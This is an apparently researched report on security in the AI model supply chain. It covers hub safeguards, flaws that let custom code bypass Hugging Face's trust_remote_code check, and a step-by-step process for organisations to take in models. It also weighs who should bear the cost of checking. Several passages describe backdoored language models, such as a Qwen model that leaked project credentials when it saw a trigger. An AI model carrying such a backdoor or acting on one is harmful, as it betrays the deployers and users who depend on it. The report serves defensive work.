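Siddiq and colleagues' January 2026 study of custom code also compares the protections on five hubs. The researchers started with 15 hubs and kept those whose repositories they could list in full and whose models could run custom code through standard loading software. They identified repositories with such code by their tags and file names. They then traced which files the loading software would reach, to exclude scripts that never run during loading. This left 67,009 of 128,487 Python files.

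The comparison of protections is based on each hub's documentation and public source code as of October 2025. "None documented" in the table means that the hub had not publicly described a safeguard, though it might have had one.

| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Automatic scanning | Check on publishers | Protection against custom code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 of 2,107,935 (1.7%) | Several scanners | Badges for verified organisations | Warnings; the user must allow the code |
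| OpenCSG | 6,165 of 192,556 (3.2%) | None documented | None; relies on community trust | None documented |
| ModelScope | 3,193 of 68,736 (4.6%) | None documented | None | Warning only after download |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 of 26 | None documented | None | Prompt before loading |
| OpenMMLab | 16 of 16 | None documented | Maintainers review each contribution | None documented, apart from the review |

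Hugging Face has by far the most safeguards. Its badge for organisations confirms their identity but does not mean that anyone has audited their models. OpenMMLab has the strictest rule for publishers, but reviewing everything is practical there because it has only 16 repositories. No hub in the study fully isolates custom code from the rest of the user's machine.

The study is better evidence of exposure to attack than of actual attacks. Bandit, the code checker, found at least one weakness in 31.9% of OpenCSG's repositories with custom code, compared with 6.7% of ModelScope's, but most of its findings on both were minor. A separate search for known malware patterns matched 7% of the Hugging Face repositories. More than four-fifths of those matches were for a 3D drawing format, and many others were for code that appears to check whether it is running on a virtual machine. The paper's conclusion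 refers to "malicious code", but these results do not establish that any of the code was malicious.

Disabling a malicious model on one hub does not remove copies that other hubs have already imported. OpenCSG gained thousands of repositories with custom code in the summer of 2024, and Siddiq and colleagues attribute the rise to a new feature that imports repositories from elsewhere in bulk.

The study leaves out Kaggle, NVIDIA's catalogue, Ollama and the large cloud providers' catalogues. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue and Kaggle has tested signing, but a signature does not show that anyone has scanned the files. Ollama was still offering a copy of one of the malicious GGUF files after Hugging Face had disabled the original. Developers in the study had trouble deploying models with custom code on managed cloud services such as Amazon's SageMaker, partly because the services restrict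 running such code. These restrictions are inconvenient for developers but safer than running any code that comes with a model.

### Can users rely on the custom-code setting?

Hugging Face's loading libraries are supposed to refuse to run a publisher's Python code unless the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. In 2026 the security firm Zafran found several ways around this check in diffusers, which has about seven million downloads a month.

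Hugging Face's Diffusers library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another. If the user had not chosen a custom program, a bug made the loader look for a file called None.py. The check ignored that file, so an attacker could use it to run code without permission. In another attack, the publisher changed the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the download. Hugging Face moved the check to the loading step in a release on 1 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Hugging Face has also acknowledged a similar flaw that Zafran reported in the Transformers library.

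Even a working check depends on users understanding what they are agreeing to. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 developer discussions about these settings and found that many people thought `trust_remote_code` only let the software load a model's metadata, not run code.

### Do warnings change what developers use?

Flagged models remain in wide use, but nobody has measured whether they would be more popular without the warnings. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database listed as having a security issue in January 2026. They searched public code on GitHub for the models' names and traced fine-tuned copies and online demonstrations on Hugging Face.

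They found mentions of 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) across 5,040 GitHub repositories. Developers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones, 43 of which were also flagged. Another 1,239 demonstrations on Hugging Face referred to a flagged model.

A sentiment classifier from the account lxyuan had more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 demonstrations. It also had 24 fine-tuned descendants, only four of which had moved to safetensors. A problem in a single popular pickle file can spread to many copies whose own pages may show no warning.

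These figures cover models that a scanner flagged as vulnerable, which does not necessarily make them malicious. The most widely fine-tuned one was YOLO11, published by its developer, Ultralytics. The one that appeared most often in code was a test model from Hugging Face. Since most "unsafe" labels on pickle files are probably mistaken, many developers who used a flagged model may have taken little risk.

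A program may also mention a model in its code without loading it, so Nguyen and colleagues examined how a smaller set of programs used 289 of the models. They found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its reported weakness. Some of these may be harmless, because the researchers counted calls to PyTorch's loading function that did not mention the weights-only restriction, which recent versions of PyTorch apply by default.

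The study cannot show whether warnings deter developers, because it has no comparison group of similar models without flags and some developers may have adopted a model before it was flagged. It does suggest that warnings might fail because a developer usually writes the model's name into a program, which then downloads the model without anyone opening the page where the warning appears. Nguyen and colleagues found nothing in the loading frameworks that blocks a flagged model or warns the user about it. They also found no check of a model's origin or integrity in any of the recurring code patterns they identified.

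Some outside services send warnings to software. The security company Socket scans both model files and the code that comes with them, and its results can include an instruction to reject the model, based on the customer's own policy (Jiang, 2025, *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem*). The service was experimental at launch, and automated access required a paid plan.

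### What else could a hub do?

With current tools, a hub that blocked every model flagged by a scanner would mostly punish honest publishers. If JFrog's estimate of false positives held for all the models that Protect AI has flagged, blocking them would remove nearly 50,000 harmless models to stop about 2,000 harmful ones. Blocking makes more sense for the few files that a person has confirmed as malicious or that several good scanners flag.

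A milder option would be to quarantine each new version, keeping it private until the scans finished. This would delay most publishers by a few minutes, but flagged versions would stay private until a person reviewed them. Hugging Face gains about 6,500 repositories of all kinds each day. If scanners flagged 1.3% of them, the same share that Protect AI flagged among models, reviewers would have about 85 cases a day, or about 14 hours of work at ten minutes each. The workload would be larger in practice because the hub would also have to quarantine updates. Mir2k, for example, added its malicious command four days after its first upload.

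If the hub only warns about flagged models, it could at least put the warnings where developers will see them. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the download software should warn the user, or ask for approval, when a program requests a flagged model. Automated systems would sometimes stop for a false alarm, and the publisher of the wrongly flagged model would lose users. The hub would need a fast and visible way to appeal, and CIRCL could not find one. But the warnings would reach people who never visit the model's page, and they would harm honest publishers far less than blocking would.

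Verifying every publisher would make impersonation harder, but it would burden independent developers, who accounted for 39% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025. Some of them may have good reasons to stay anonymous. A hub could limit the requirement to accounts that use a well-known company's name or reach the trending list, where much of the fake Privacy Filter's audience found it. Verification does not help if an attacker takes over a genuine account, and a verification badge may then make the malicious update more convincing.

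Finally, the hub could countersign a model after scanning it by signing a record of the exact version, the scanners used and their results. A deployer's software could check this record automatically, and the publisher would have nothing extra to do. The record would have to state which scanners could read each file. Otherwise, a model in an unusual format could get a clean result even though no scanner had read it, as happened with Hugging Face's "Safe" label on the Skops test attacks.

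## What should an organisation check before it runs a model?

An organisation should confirm who published the model, save an exact copy, inspect and test that copy, and let its servers run only copies that have passed. This process is called model intake.

The main official advice is NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which cyber security agencies from eight countries, including Australia, Britain and the United States, issued in March 2026. It revises guidance that Australia published in October 2025. An Australian note on the revision, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists performance testing of models among the additions. The agencies recommend most of the steps below but let each organisation decide which to prioritise.

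Suppose a retailer wants Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to answer questions on its website. The table shows what each step needs, what evidence it produces and what it protects against.

| Step | What goes in | Evidence that comes out | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the publisher | The developer's website and the hub page | Account name, link and date | False identity |
| Fix the version | The repository's list of changes | Identifier of one exact version | Later malicious changes |
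| Choose data-only files | The list of files in that version | Files to keep and files to leave out | Code that runs on loading |
| Copy to an internal store | The chosen files | A hash for every file | Changes or deletions on the hub |
| Verify the signature | The copy and the name of the expected signer | "Valid", "invalid" or "unsigned" | Altered copies |
| Scan | The copy | Each scanner's result for each file | Malicious code and templates |
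| Load in isolation | Files that passed the scan | A log of programs started and connections attempted | Malicious code the scanner missed |
| Test behaviour | The exact files and software planned for use | Questions, answers and scores | Poor models and some backdoors |
| Record the decision | All the evidence so far | An approval for a stated use | Use in riskier settings |
| Sign the approved copy | The approved files | The retailer's own signature | Tampering inside the company |
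| Check at start-up | The signed copy and the list of approvals | A log of starts and refusals | Unapproved models |

### Choosing and copying the files

The retailer should start at Alibaba's own website and follow its link to the hub, because a search or a trending list can lead to an imitation. NCSC-NZ says using reputable sources is simple and effective, but advises treating everything from the web as untrusted. A genuine page offers little protection if an attacker has taken over the account or if Alibaba has unknowingly published a poisoned model.

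Each version of a model on the Hugging Face hub has its own identifier. Unless a program specifies one, it usually downloads the newest version. Hugging Face advises developers to specify the version and preview a download, but Nguyen and colleagues note that nothing enforces this.

Staying on one version of Mir2k's models would have kept out the malicious command that Mir2k later added, but not the trojan already in the files.

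The retailer should copy only the weights in safetensors format, the settings and the chat template, and leave out any pickle files. NCSC-NZ finds that safer formats rarely have significant downsides. If the model needs Python code from the publisher, a programmer has to read the code first. If the retailer wants a smaller, quantized model, it can convert Alibaba's weights itself or put Unsloth's GGUF file through the same process, but then it must trust Unsloth as well as Alibaba.

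Only one machine, used for intake, should be able to download from hubs. It places the files in a quarantine area that the website's servers cannot read, and computes their hashes. The retailer then has a copy that nobody on the hub can change. An employee with write access to this copy could still replace a file, so few people should have that access.

### Verifying and scanning the copy

An organisation should check a model's signature before testing its behaviour. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior". They point out that behavioural tests cannot establish which model is being tested.

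Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe recently planted a lasting backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters, according to Help Net Security. Checking the model against the developer's signature would expose the change, but a tester without the signature would have to find the backdoor's trigger.

If Alibaba has not signed the version, the retailer cannot make this check. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. This record prevents a later reader from assuming that the model passed the check.

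The retailer should then scan every file and compare the chat template with one from the original developer. It also has to check whether each scanner can read each format, because Digregorio and colleagues found that a scanner may report a clean result only because it could not read the file. Someone also has to investigate false alarms. If nobody has the time or skill, staff will learn to ignore the scanner.

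### Why the loader's safety setting is not enough

It is risky for a company to skip the internal copy and rely on the `trust_remote_code` setting to block a publisher's Python code. The flaws that Zafran disclosed in July 2026 in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, illustrate this risk. The retailer would more likely use Transformers, which had a related flaw.

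Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, according to Zaban and Shani's *FaceHugger* (2026), and Hugging Face released a corrected version six weeks later. Until then, the setting was unreliable, and most users had no reason to doubt it.

Using a fixed copy of a model prevents the attack in which the publisher changes the repository between the library's check and its download. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, states that the attack fails if the user specifies an exact version or loads the model from a local folder.

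In another of the flaws, Diffusers skipped the check when it loaded a model from a local folder, so custom code already in the folder could run, according to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026). The entry advises users who cannot update at once to search the folder for unexpected Python files. In a variant of this flaw, a program that loaded a local model could fetch unchecked code from a separate hub repository. Blocking internet access would have prevented that download.

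The flaw in Transformers affects people who have already agreed to run a publisher's code. The publisher can replace that code just before the download, and in some cases the library prints a warning but runs the new code anyway. The warning recommends pinning the code to a specific version. A company that read the code and then loaded that same copy would not receive the replacement.

The name of a setting can also make people less careful. Digregorio and colleagues, who had found ways around Keras's "safe mode", asked 53 practitioners how comfortable they would feel loading a shared Keras model with the setting off and with it on. With it on, the average answer rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to eight.

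### Loading and testing the model

The retailer should first load the model on a machine that has no passwords or keys and no connection to the internet or other company systems, and use monitoring software to record what the machine does. A language model loading from local files does not need to contact a remote server, so any attempt to do so is a strong warning sign.

Hugging Face's July 2026 breach shows why the machine should hold no credentials. According to Zaban and Shani, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines. The attacker then collected cloud credentials and used them to reach several internal groups of servers.

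Malicious code may stay inactive for days or while it is on a test machine, so the restrictions should stay in place once the model is in use. The help desk model needs to connect only to the website and perhaps the order system, so a firewall can block everything else. Jeremy Powell, security chief at the software company Sumo Logic, told Infosecurity Magazine that "unglamorous" controls on outgoing traffic, network access and credentials are the ones that matter now.

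Next, the retailer tests the model's answers, using the same files, template and software as on the website. It could give the model 300 randomly chosen past customer questions and have experienced staff judge the replies. A sample of that size has about a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects one conversation in 100. The test should also include requests for somebody else's address or for a refund the customer is not owed.

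These questions would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in an earlier Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor, according to Help Net Security. When the model ran inside a coding tool and saw the trigger, it disclosed the project's credentials.

The retailer can reduce the harm from such a model by limiting its permissions. The software around the model should let it see only the logged-in customer's orders, and a person should approve refunds.

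NCSC-NZ recommends repeating performance tests throughout a model's life. It also warns organisations to protect the reference data for these tests. If someone has altered the expected answers, comparing the model's outputs with them is worthless.

### Approving the model and controlling what runs

The retailer then writes a short record of the decision. It should list the file hashes, the test results, any gaps such as a missing signature, who approved the model and the permitted use. Approval for the help desk should not cover a coding assistant that can run commands, because a backdoor could do far more harm in the coding assistant. This step fails when approvers sign the record without reading the evidence.

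After approval, the retailer signs the copy with its own key. The signature confirms that these are the files the retailer tested, even if the original publisher never signed them. It should cover the template and settings as well as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses tampered templates and succeeds when defenders sign only some of the files. Signing all the files and verifying them each time the model runs would prevent the attack, but not if the retailer had already approved a malicious template.

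The software that starts models on the retailer's servers should refuse any copy without this signature. Even so, a server can still run approved weights with compromised software. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that current methods verify the model but not the rest of the system it runs on. The retailer can reduce this gap by signing the model and the loading software it tested as one package.

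Employees can avoid all these checks by running a model on their own laptops. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls unapproved use of AI "shadow AI". ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to find out why employees use these tools and to offer secure alternatives. If approval takes two months, people will try to bypass it, so the internal store should already contain a few useful models.

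### Updates and recalls

A new version of a model is a new set of files, so it should go through the whole process again. The retailer should turn off automatic model updates, since an untested version could otherwise reach customers.

The software that loads models needs quicker updates. A company that kept its old version of Diffusers to avoid disruption would also have kept the flaws. Digregorio and colleagues found that many users are slow to update. After Keras released important security fixes, some versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones. The retailer should install security fixes promptly, then repeat a short set of behavioural tests.

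A model the retailer has already approved may turn out to be malicious, and the retailer may have to discover this for itself. Programmers who use ordinary software packages can get automatic warnings about known flaws, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. Someone at the retailer should therefore follow security news and check the source page of every approved model. This is feasible for five models but not for 500, which is a good reason to keep the list of approved models short.

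To recall a model, the retailer looks up its hash in the approval records, finds every system that uses it, withdraws the approval and stops all running copies. The start-up check has to include the current list of approvals as well as the signature, because a recalled model's signature remains valid. If malicious code could have run, the retailer also has to replace passwords and keys and investigate the affected machines.

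Some copies of a model are hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues identified 111 GitHub repositories that mentioned flagged models and had also published software packages. Most of the 185 packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Deleting a model from the internal store does not remove it from such an image, so the retailer should record which images and fine-tuned models it builds from each approved copy.

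It should also keep the previous approved model ready as a replacement. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the cloud security firm Sysdig, told Infosecurity Magazine that companies should back up model weights as carefully as databases. An untouched copy of the recalled model is also worth keeping in quarantine for investigators to examine.

### Models inside products and behind APIs

The retailer might instead buy help desk software that already contains a model. The supplier may not let customers open the files, so the retailer has to rely partly on the supplier's answers. The retailer should ask for the model's name, exact version and hash, and ask who converted it and which checks the supplier ran.

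NCSC-NZ recommends asking for an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and software in the product. It also advises organisations to put security requirements, such as audit rights, in the contract and to make sure suppliers report flaws and incidents. The retailer should add a requirement that the supplier give notice before changing the model. If the product runs on the retailer's own servers, the retailer can still block unnecessary connections and test the product's answers.

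When an organisation uses a model through an application programming interface (API), the model runs on the provider's computers, and the organisation's software only sends it questions and receives answers. The organisation therefore cannot hash or scan the weights. Malicious code in the model's files would run on the provider's machines, although a breach there could expose the organisation's data. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and GCSCC, a cyber security centre at Oxford University, warns that buyers of such services may not know how the provider built the model, what data it used or how it handles updates.

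The retailer can choose a dated version if the provider offers one, send as little customer data as possible and restrict what the model can do. It can also ask the same test questions every week. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the provider had changed something, but not what. If the provider does not offer fixed versions, the retailer cannot be sure that the model it tested is the one its customers are using.

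### How many organisations do this?

No independent survey appears to have measured how many organisations follow the full process. The available evidence suggests that thorough checks are uncommon.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 95 GitHub developers who use models from Hugging Face. When asked how they verify a model's base model, 40% said they use information on the platform, such as tags and model cards. Only 14.7% said they inspect the weights or carry out a manual audit. Among their three main concerns, 18.9% of the developers named security flaws in the weights or code, while 42.1% named models that perform worse than claimed.

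The survey covers individual developers, many of whom may work on small projects, and only about 5% of the people invited took part. Ajibode and colleagues also asked what users do when they suspect a flaw in a base model. Most rely on testing their own systems' behaviour and seldom trace systematically which systems depend on the model, which would make a recall slow.

Plexal and GCSCC surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations before a workshop on AI supply chains, and 14 of them (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its own supply chain. The result is weak evidence about companies in general, because the sample was small, some of the 14 worked for the same organisation, and the respondents had all agreed to attend the workshop.

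In public code that used flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues found a lack of origin and integrity checks, as well as 48 places where the code explicitly allowed the publisher's Python code to run. The study would not detect any checks that companies made before their programs loaded the models. But many of these programs name a model on the public hub directly, whereas a company with an internal store would normally point its programs there.

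### A shorter process for a small firm

A ten-person online shop cannot run a signing system or investigate hundreds of scanner alarms. It could choose one model from a well-known developer's own account, in safetensors format and with no custom code. It would then download a specific version, save it where staff cannot change the files by accident, and record the files' hashes in a spreadsheet kept elsewhere. Checking the files against those hashes before each installation can replace the company signature.

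The shop should also verify the developer's signature if there is one, run one scanner and compare the model's template with the developer's version. A technician can then run the model in a container with no internet access and try 100 real customer questions. This test has about a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one conversation in 100, so staff should also read a sample of live conversations in the first weeks. One named person should handle security updates and know how to turn the model off.

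If nobody can do this work, the shop is probably better off paying for an API from an established provider. It gives up control over the model, but it no longer has to load strangers' files on its own machines. If it runs a model itself, downloading only from the original developer is the easiest protection, since most confirmed attacks came from impostors and little-known accounts.

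## Why should platforms and organisations do this work, rather than each user?

When thousands of organisations download the same model, checking it once for everyone takes far less work than having each organisation check it separately. The hub is usually the best place for that check because every download passes through it. Some decisions still belong to the deployer, because only the deployer knows what the model will do and how much harm a failure would cause.

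### The cheapest preventer

The standard view among economists who study law is that whoever could have prevented an accident most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", should pay for it. The idea comes from Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman ranks it as the most important book in half a century on the theory of tort (the law on compensation for harm outside a contract).

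Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that if people could bargain at no cost, they would agree that whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply should take the precaution. Strangers cannot negotiate over every possible accident, so courts should put the loss on the party who would have agreed to take the precaution. Companies that download a free model are like these strangers, since hardly any of them will negotiate with its publisher or the hub.

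A court also has to decide how much care is enough. The best-known test comes from an American case about a barge, the Anna C, which sank in New York harbour in January 1944. After a tug's crew adjusted the barge's mooring lines, the lines failed and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the day before and nobody noticed the damage.

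In deciding the case, Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that a barge owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the size of the loss. He added that the danger varies with the place and time, and is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour.

The barge's owner was also a victim, since it had lost its barge. But it had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking because it had left the barge unattended during working hours without an excuse. The tug's owner and the company that had hired the tug each owed another third. A deployer that skips an easy check is in a similar position to the barge's owner, because it could have prevented some of the harm even though someone else caused the danger.

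Hand's test is hard to apply to models because nobody knows P, the probability of harm, precisely. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, preferred a test in which the court doesn't do this calculation, but decides which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them. For malicious files on a hub, that party is probably the hub, because it receives millions of uploads and learns which ones turned out to be harmful.

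### What each party knows and controls

The cheapest preventer is different for different kinds of harm, because each party has different information.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it can do cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The training data and every step in making the model | The files before upload | Sign the files and record how it made them |
| Hub | The account's history and other uploads like this one | Whether people can download the model, and what warnings they see | Scan each file once and warn people who have downloaded it |
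| Deployer | The model's task and the data it will handle | Permissions and network access | Limit what a bad model could do |
| End user | Often not even which model is answering | Almost nothing | Report strange answers |

In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues identify eight points where a model can be attacked between its source and its users. These points include the training process, the software it depends on and the hub itself. No party in the table controls all eight.

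An honest publisher can prevent many problems most easily because it already knows what data it used, while an outsider may have no way to find out. This matters more now that fewer publishers share that information. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data made up 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

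A malicious publisher could prevent the harm simply by not uploading the model, but making the publisher legally responsible does little good if nobody can find them. Schäfer and Schönenberger point out that liability loses much of its effect when the person who caused the harm stays anonymous or cannot afford to pay. It also weakens when the damage is spread so widely that no victim has much reason to sue. All of these conditions are likely when a throwaway account uploads a program that steals passwords, so prevention falls to the hub and the deployer.

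Either the platform or organisation supplying a file or the user can scan it for malicious code. If one does it well, the other gains little by repeating it, which can lead both to do too little. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) analyses accidents that either of two parties could prevent. If neither knows the other's costs, they cannot tell in advance which of them a court would call the cheapest preventer. A precaution by one also protects the other from liability, so each has a reason to hold back and hope that the other acts. The paper calls this a "tragedy of common safety".

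Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer a fixed rule with a fine for breaking it, whether or not an accident follows. Applied to models, such a rule could require a hub to scan every file in a format its scanners can read and to show which files it could not scan. Deployers would then know which files still needed checking. However, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa assume an ideal regulator and acknowledge that private interests may capture a real one. A scanning firm, for example, would have a strong reason to lobby for a rule that required its product.

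### One review for 2,000 organisations

An illustrative example shows why a shared check makes sense. Suppose 2,000 organisations use a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, and a malicious model would cost each organisation $200,000. An expert review that would reveal the problem costs $500.

One organisation's expected loss is $200,000 divided by 10,000, or $20, so by Hand's test it has no reason to spend $500 on a review. The 2,000 organisations' combined expected loss is $40,000, which is 80 times the cost of one review. If each ordered its own review, they would spend $1 million to avoid that $40,000 loss.

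A shared review becomes worthwhile once more than 25 organisations use the model. If the review caught only half of malicious models, the threshold would be 50.

The 2,000 organisations could each pay 25 cents, but collecting the money would cost more than that, and each organisation would do best by letting the others pay. A hub avoids both problems because it already deals with all of them and can cover the cost from its general income. An industry group or a government could also pay for reviews.

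The losses in this example would all come from the same event. If the model is malicious, the organisations could lose $400 million between them, perhaps in the same week. An organisation that considers only its own $20 has no reason to take this into account.

### Why a hub cannot review everything

Reviewing the roughly 3.2 million models on Hugging Face at $500 each would cost about $1.6 billion, and new versions would need new reviews. Most of that money would go on models that hardly anyone uses. A hub can scan every file automatically, but it has to choose which models its experts review.

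Popularity is an obvious basis for choosing which models to review. Longpre and colleagues, four of whom work at Hugging Face, used its internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The 200 most downloaded models in each week came to 2,875 different models and accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Reviewing these would cost about $1.4 million. But they identified the models from past downloads, whereas a hub has to guess which new ones will become popular.

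Automated downloads would also lead reviewers who rely on download counts to the wrong models. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day for each model. For some results, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

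Reviewing a popular account's process could also save effort. In this adjusted count, 16.4% of the downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025 went to a single account, lmstudio-community, which publishes converted copies of other developers' models. DeepSeek, the most downloaded original developer, had 9.6%. Reviewers could examine how lmstudio-community converts models and protects its login, then automatically check that each new file came from the same process. This review would cover far more downloads than a review of any single file.

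Reviewing only popular models would still miss most of the attacks found so far, which came from little-known accounts, so a hub should also consider how likely a model is to be malicious. Suppose a day-old account uploads a model under a famous company's name, and one in 100 such uploads is malicious. With the same $200,000 loss from a malicious model, the average loss for each organisation that uses such an upload is $2,000, so a $500 review is worthwhile even for one user. The hub can see the account's age and the borrowed name, but a program that downloads models automatically probably won't check either.

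### What only the deployer can judge

The hub does not know how a deployer will use a model. The same file might write jokes for a hobbyist, answer a retailer's customers or run commands on a bank's servers. If the bank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20 million, its expected loss is $2,000, and it should pay for a review even if nobody else does.

Schäfer and Schönenberger interpret Hand's test as a comparison of the cost of *additional* care with the harm it would prevent. This helps a deployer decide what to do after the hub has checked a model. If the hub's review catches 90% of malicious models, the retailer's expected loss falls from $20 to $2. Another $500 review would be a waste, but an automatic scan that costs a few cents may still be worthwhile, especially if it uses a different method from the hub's.

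Limiting what the model can do also remains valuable, because it reduces L. The hub cannot do this for the retailer, however good its scanners are.

Checking a signature is also the deployer's job, but software can automate most of it. According to *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), one participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 said that verifying that a downloaded model came from its claimed author was an open problem. The OMS signing format has since given publishers a standard way to provide that proof. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing the check during download is still a manual task.

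The companies and volunteers who write download software may therefore be able to prevent altered copies with the least effort. They could build the check in once, and every deployer that updated the software would receive it. Each deployer would only have to choose which signers to trust.

### Badges and false assurance

A hub that checks models may lead deployers to stop checking. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that, in the simplest case, one side gains nothing by being careful if the other always pays for the whole loss. A badge on a checked model can have a similar effect without any promise to pay, because people may believe someone else has dealt with the danger. Most practitioners surveyed by Digregorio and colleagues said a hub's scanners would make them more comfortable about loading a model.

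A hub's scanning badge could make deployers less safe. Suppose that deployers' own checks stop 60% of malicious models. The hub then introduces a badge based on a scan that stops 50%, and deployers relax their checks so much that they catch only 10% of the rest. Together, the scan and the checks now stop 55%, which is less than the deployers stopped on their own.

At present, a hub's badge would probably displace few checks, because few organisations seem to check models carefully. A useful scan would help the others from the start. The hub should still state what it checked and for which version. A plain "signed" badge could mislead people, because signatures on open hubs rarely cover templates and settings, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*.

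In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale study how hubs deal with harmful models, including ones that work as their makers intended. They distinguish between soft measures, such as asking users to accept conditions, and hard ones, such as removal. They warn that some soft measures may be "friction theatre", which slows people down without protecting anyone. A box that users must tick before downloading a flagged model would be an example if nearly everyone ticked it without reading the warning.

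### The burden on small and anonymous publishers

Stricter checks would burden a hobbyist more than Google. Independent developers' models account for a large share of downloads, and many of these developers release their work for free. If a hub charged each publisher $500 for a review, some would leave and others would stop releasing corrections.

Users should pay instead, directly or through the hub, since they receive most of the benefit. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa discuss a similar liability rule, under which a party that takes a precaution can recover its cost from the party it protected. A hub could apply the same principle by using business customers' fees to review popular models made by volunteers.

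Identity checks are harder to make fair. Gorwa and Veale recognise that these checks could exclude small developers, and a researcher who works under a repressive government may not want to send a passport to an American company. For most purposes a hub does not need the passport. If the researcher signs every release with the same key, users can verify that a new model comes from the person whose earlier work they trust, without knowing who that person is. A new pseudonym would have no record, so the hub could review its early uploads more closely.

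### The power of a few gatekeepers

A system for removing malicious models from a hub would also make it easier to carry out political requests to take models down. Gorwa and Veale discuss such requests and describe hubs as a chokepoint where a government or company can put pressure on many developers at once.

Compromised models are one of the easier cases for a hub to decide, since hardly anyone will defend a hidden program that steals passwords. A hub can limit abuse of its power to block models by giving its security team a narrow list of grounds for blocking and handling complaints about offensive or politically sensitive models separately. The decision is harder when a model behaves suspiciously but nobody can show that it contains a backdoor, and a warning is then safer than removal.

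Ownership may create conflicts of interest too. The Associated Press reported in 2026 that Nvidia would spend $13 billion on Hugging Face. Nvidia publishes its own models, so if it controlled the site's labels, it could make competing models look less safe. Scanning firms have a different conflict, because they sell protection against the threats they report.

Gorwa and Veale argue that hubs cannot and should not assess every model by themselves. They suggest that hubs use outside reviewers, gather the evidence about a disputed model in one place and let publishers appeal. For a malware warning, the evidence could be the exact file, the suspicious code and the result from each scanner. Another firm could then repeat the test, and the publisher would know which findings it had to answer. This process would take more work than an automatic label, so the hub might have to reserve it for widely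 used models.

Relying on one hub is also a security risk, as Hugging Face's breach in July 2026 showed. Organisations therefore still need to verify signatures and keep internal copies, however well the hub does its own checks.

### Hubs that stop hosting

If a hub had to pay for all the harm that its models caused, it might host far fewer. The model in the example carries an expected loss of $40,000. A review that catches 90% of malicious models reduces this to $4,000, but a hub that earns nothing from a free model would still do better by deleting it. Schäfer and Schönenberger cite research which found that many makers of ordinary products reacted in this way, leaving the market as liability grew.

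Gorwa and Veale consider the possibility that strict moderation would push people towards peer-to-peer file sharing, in which users send files directly to one another. The models would still circulate, but nobody would scan them before others received them, and no central operator could withdraw them afterwards. Moderation meant to protect users would therefore make some of them less safe.

A duty to take reasonable care puts much less pressure on a hub to leave. In the example, the hub could spend $500 on a review and owe nothing if a well-hidden attack got through. It would have to pay only if it had skipped a step that a reasonable hub would have taken, such as scanning a common file format or acting on a credible report.

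This rule also gives deployers a reason to be careful, because they would bear the loss whenever the hub had made the required checks. But courts would have to decide what a reasonable hub would do, which is hard because scanners and attacks change quickly. If courts demanded too much, small hubs might close, leaving Hugging Face with even more power. The required checks should therefore depend on a hub's size and on what existing tools can do at a reasonable cost.

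## Which standards and certificates for model provenance exist?

Standards exist for recording where a model came from and for developing it securely. Auditors can also certify how a company manages its AI work, but there appears to be no certificate that a particular model is free of tampering or backdoors.

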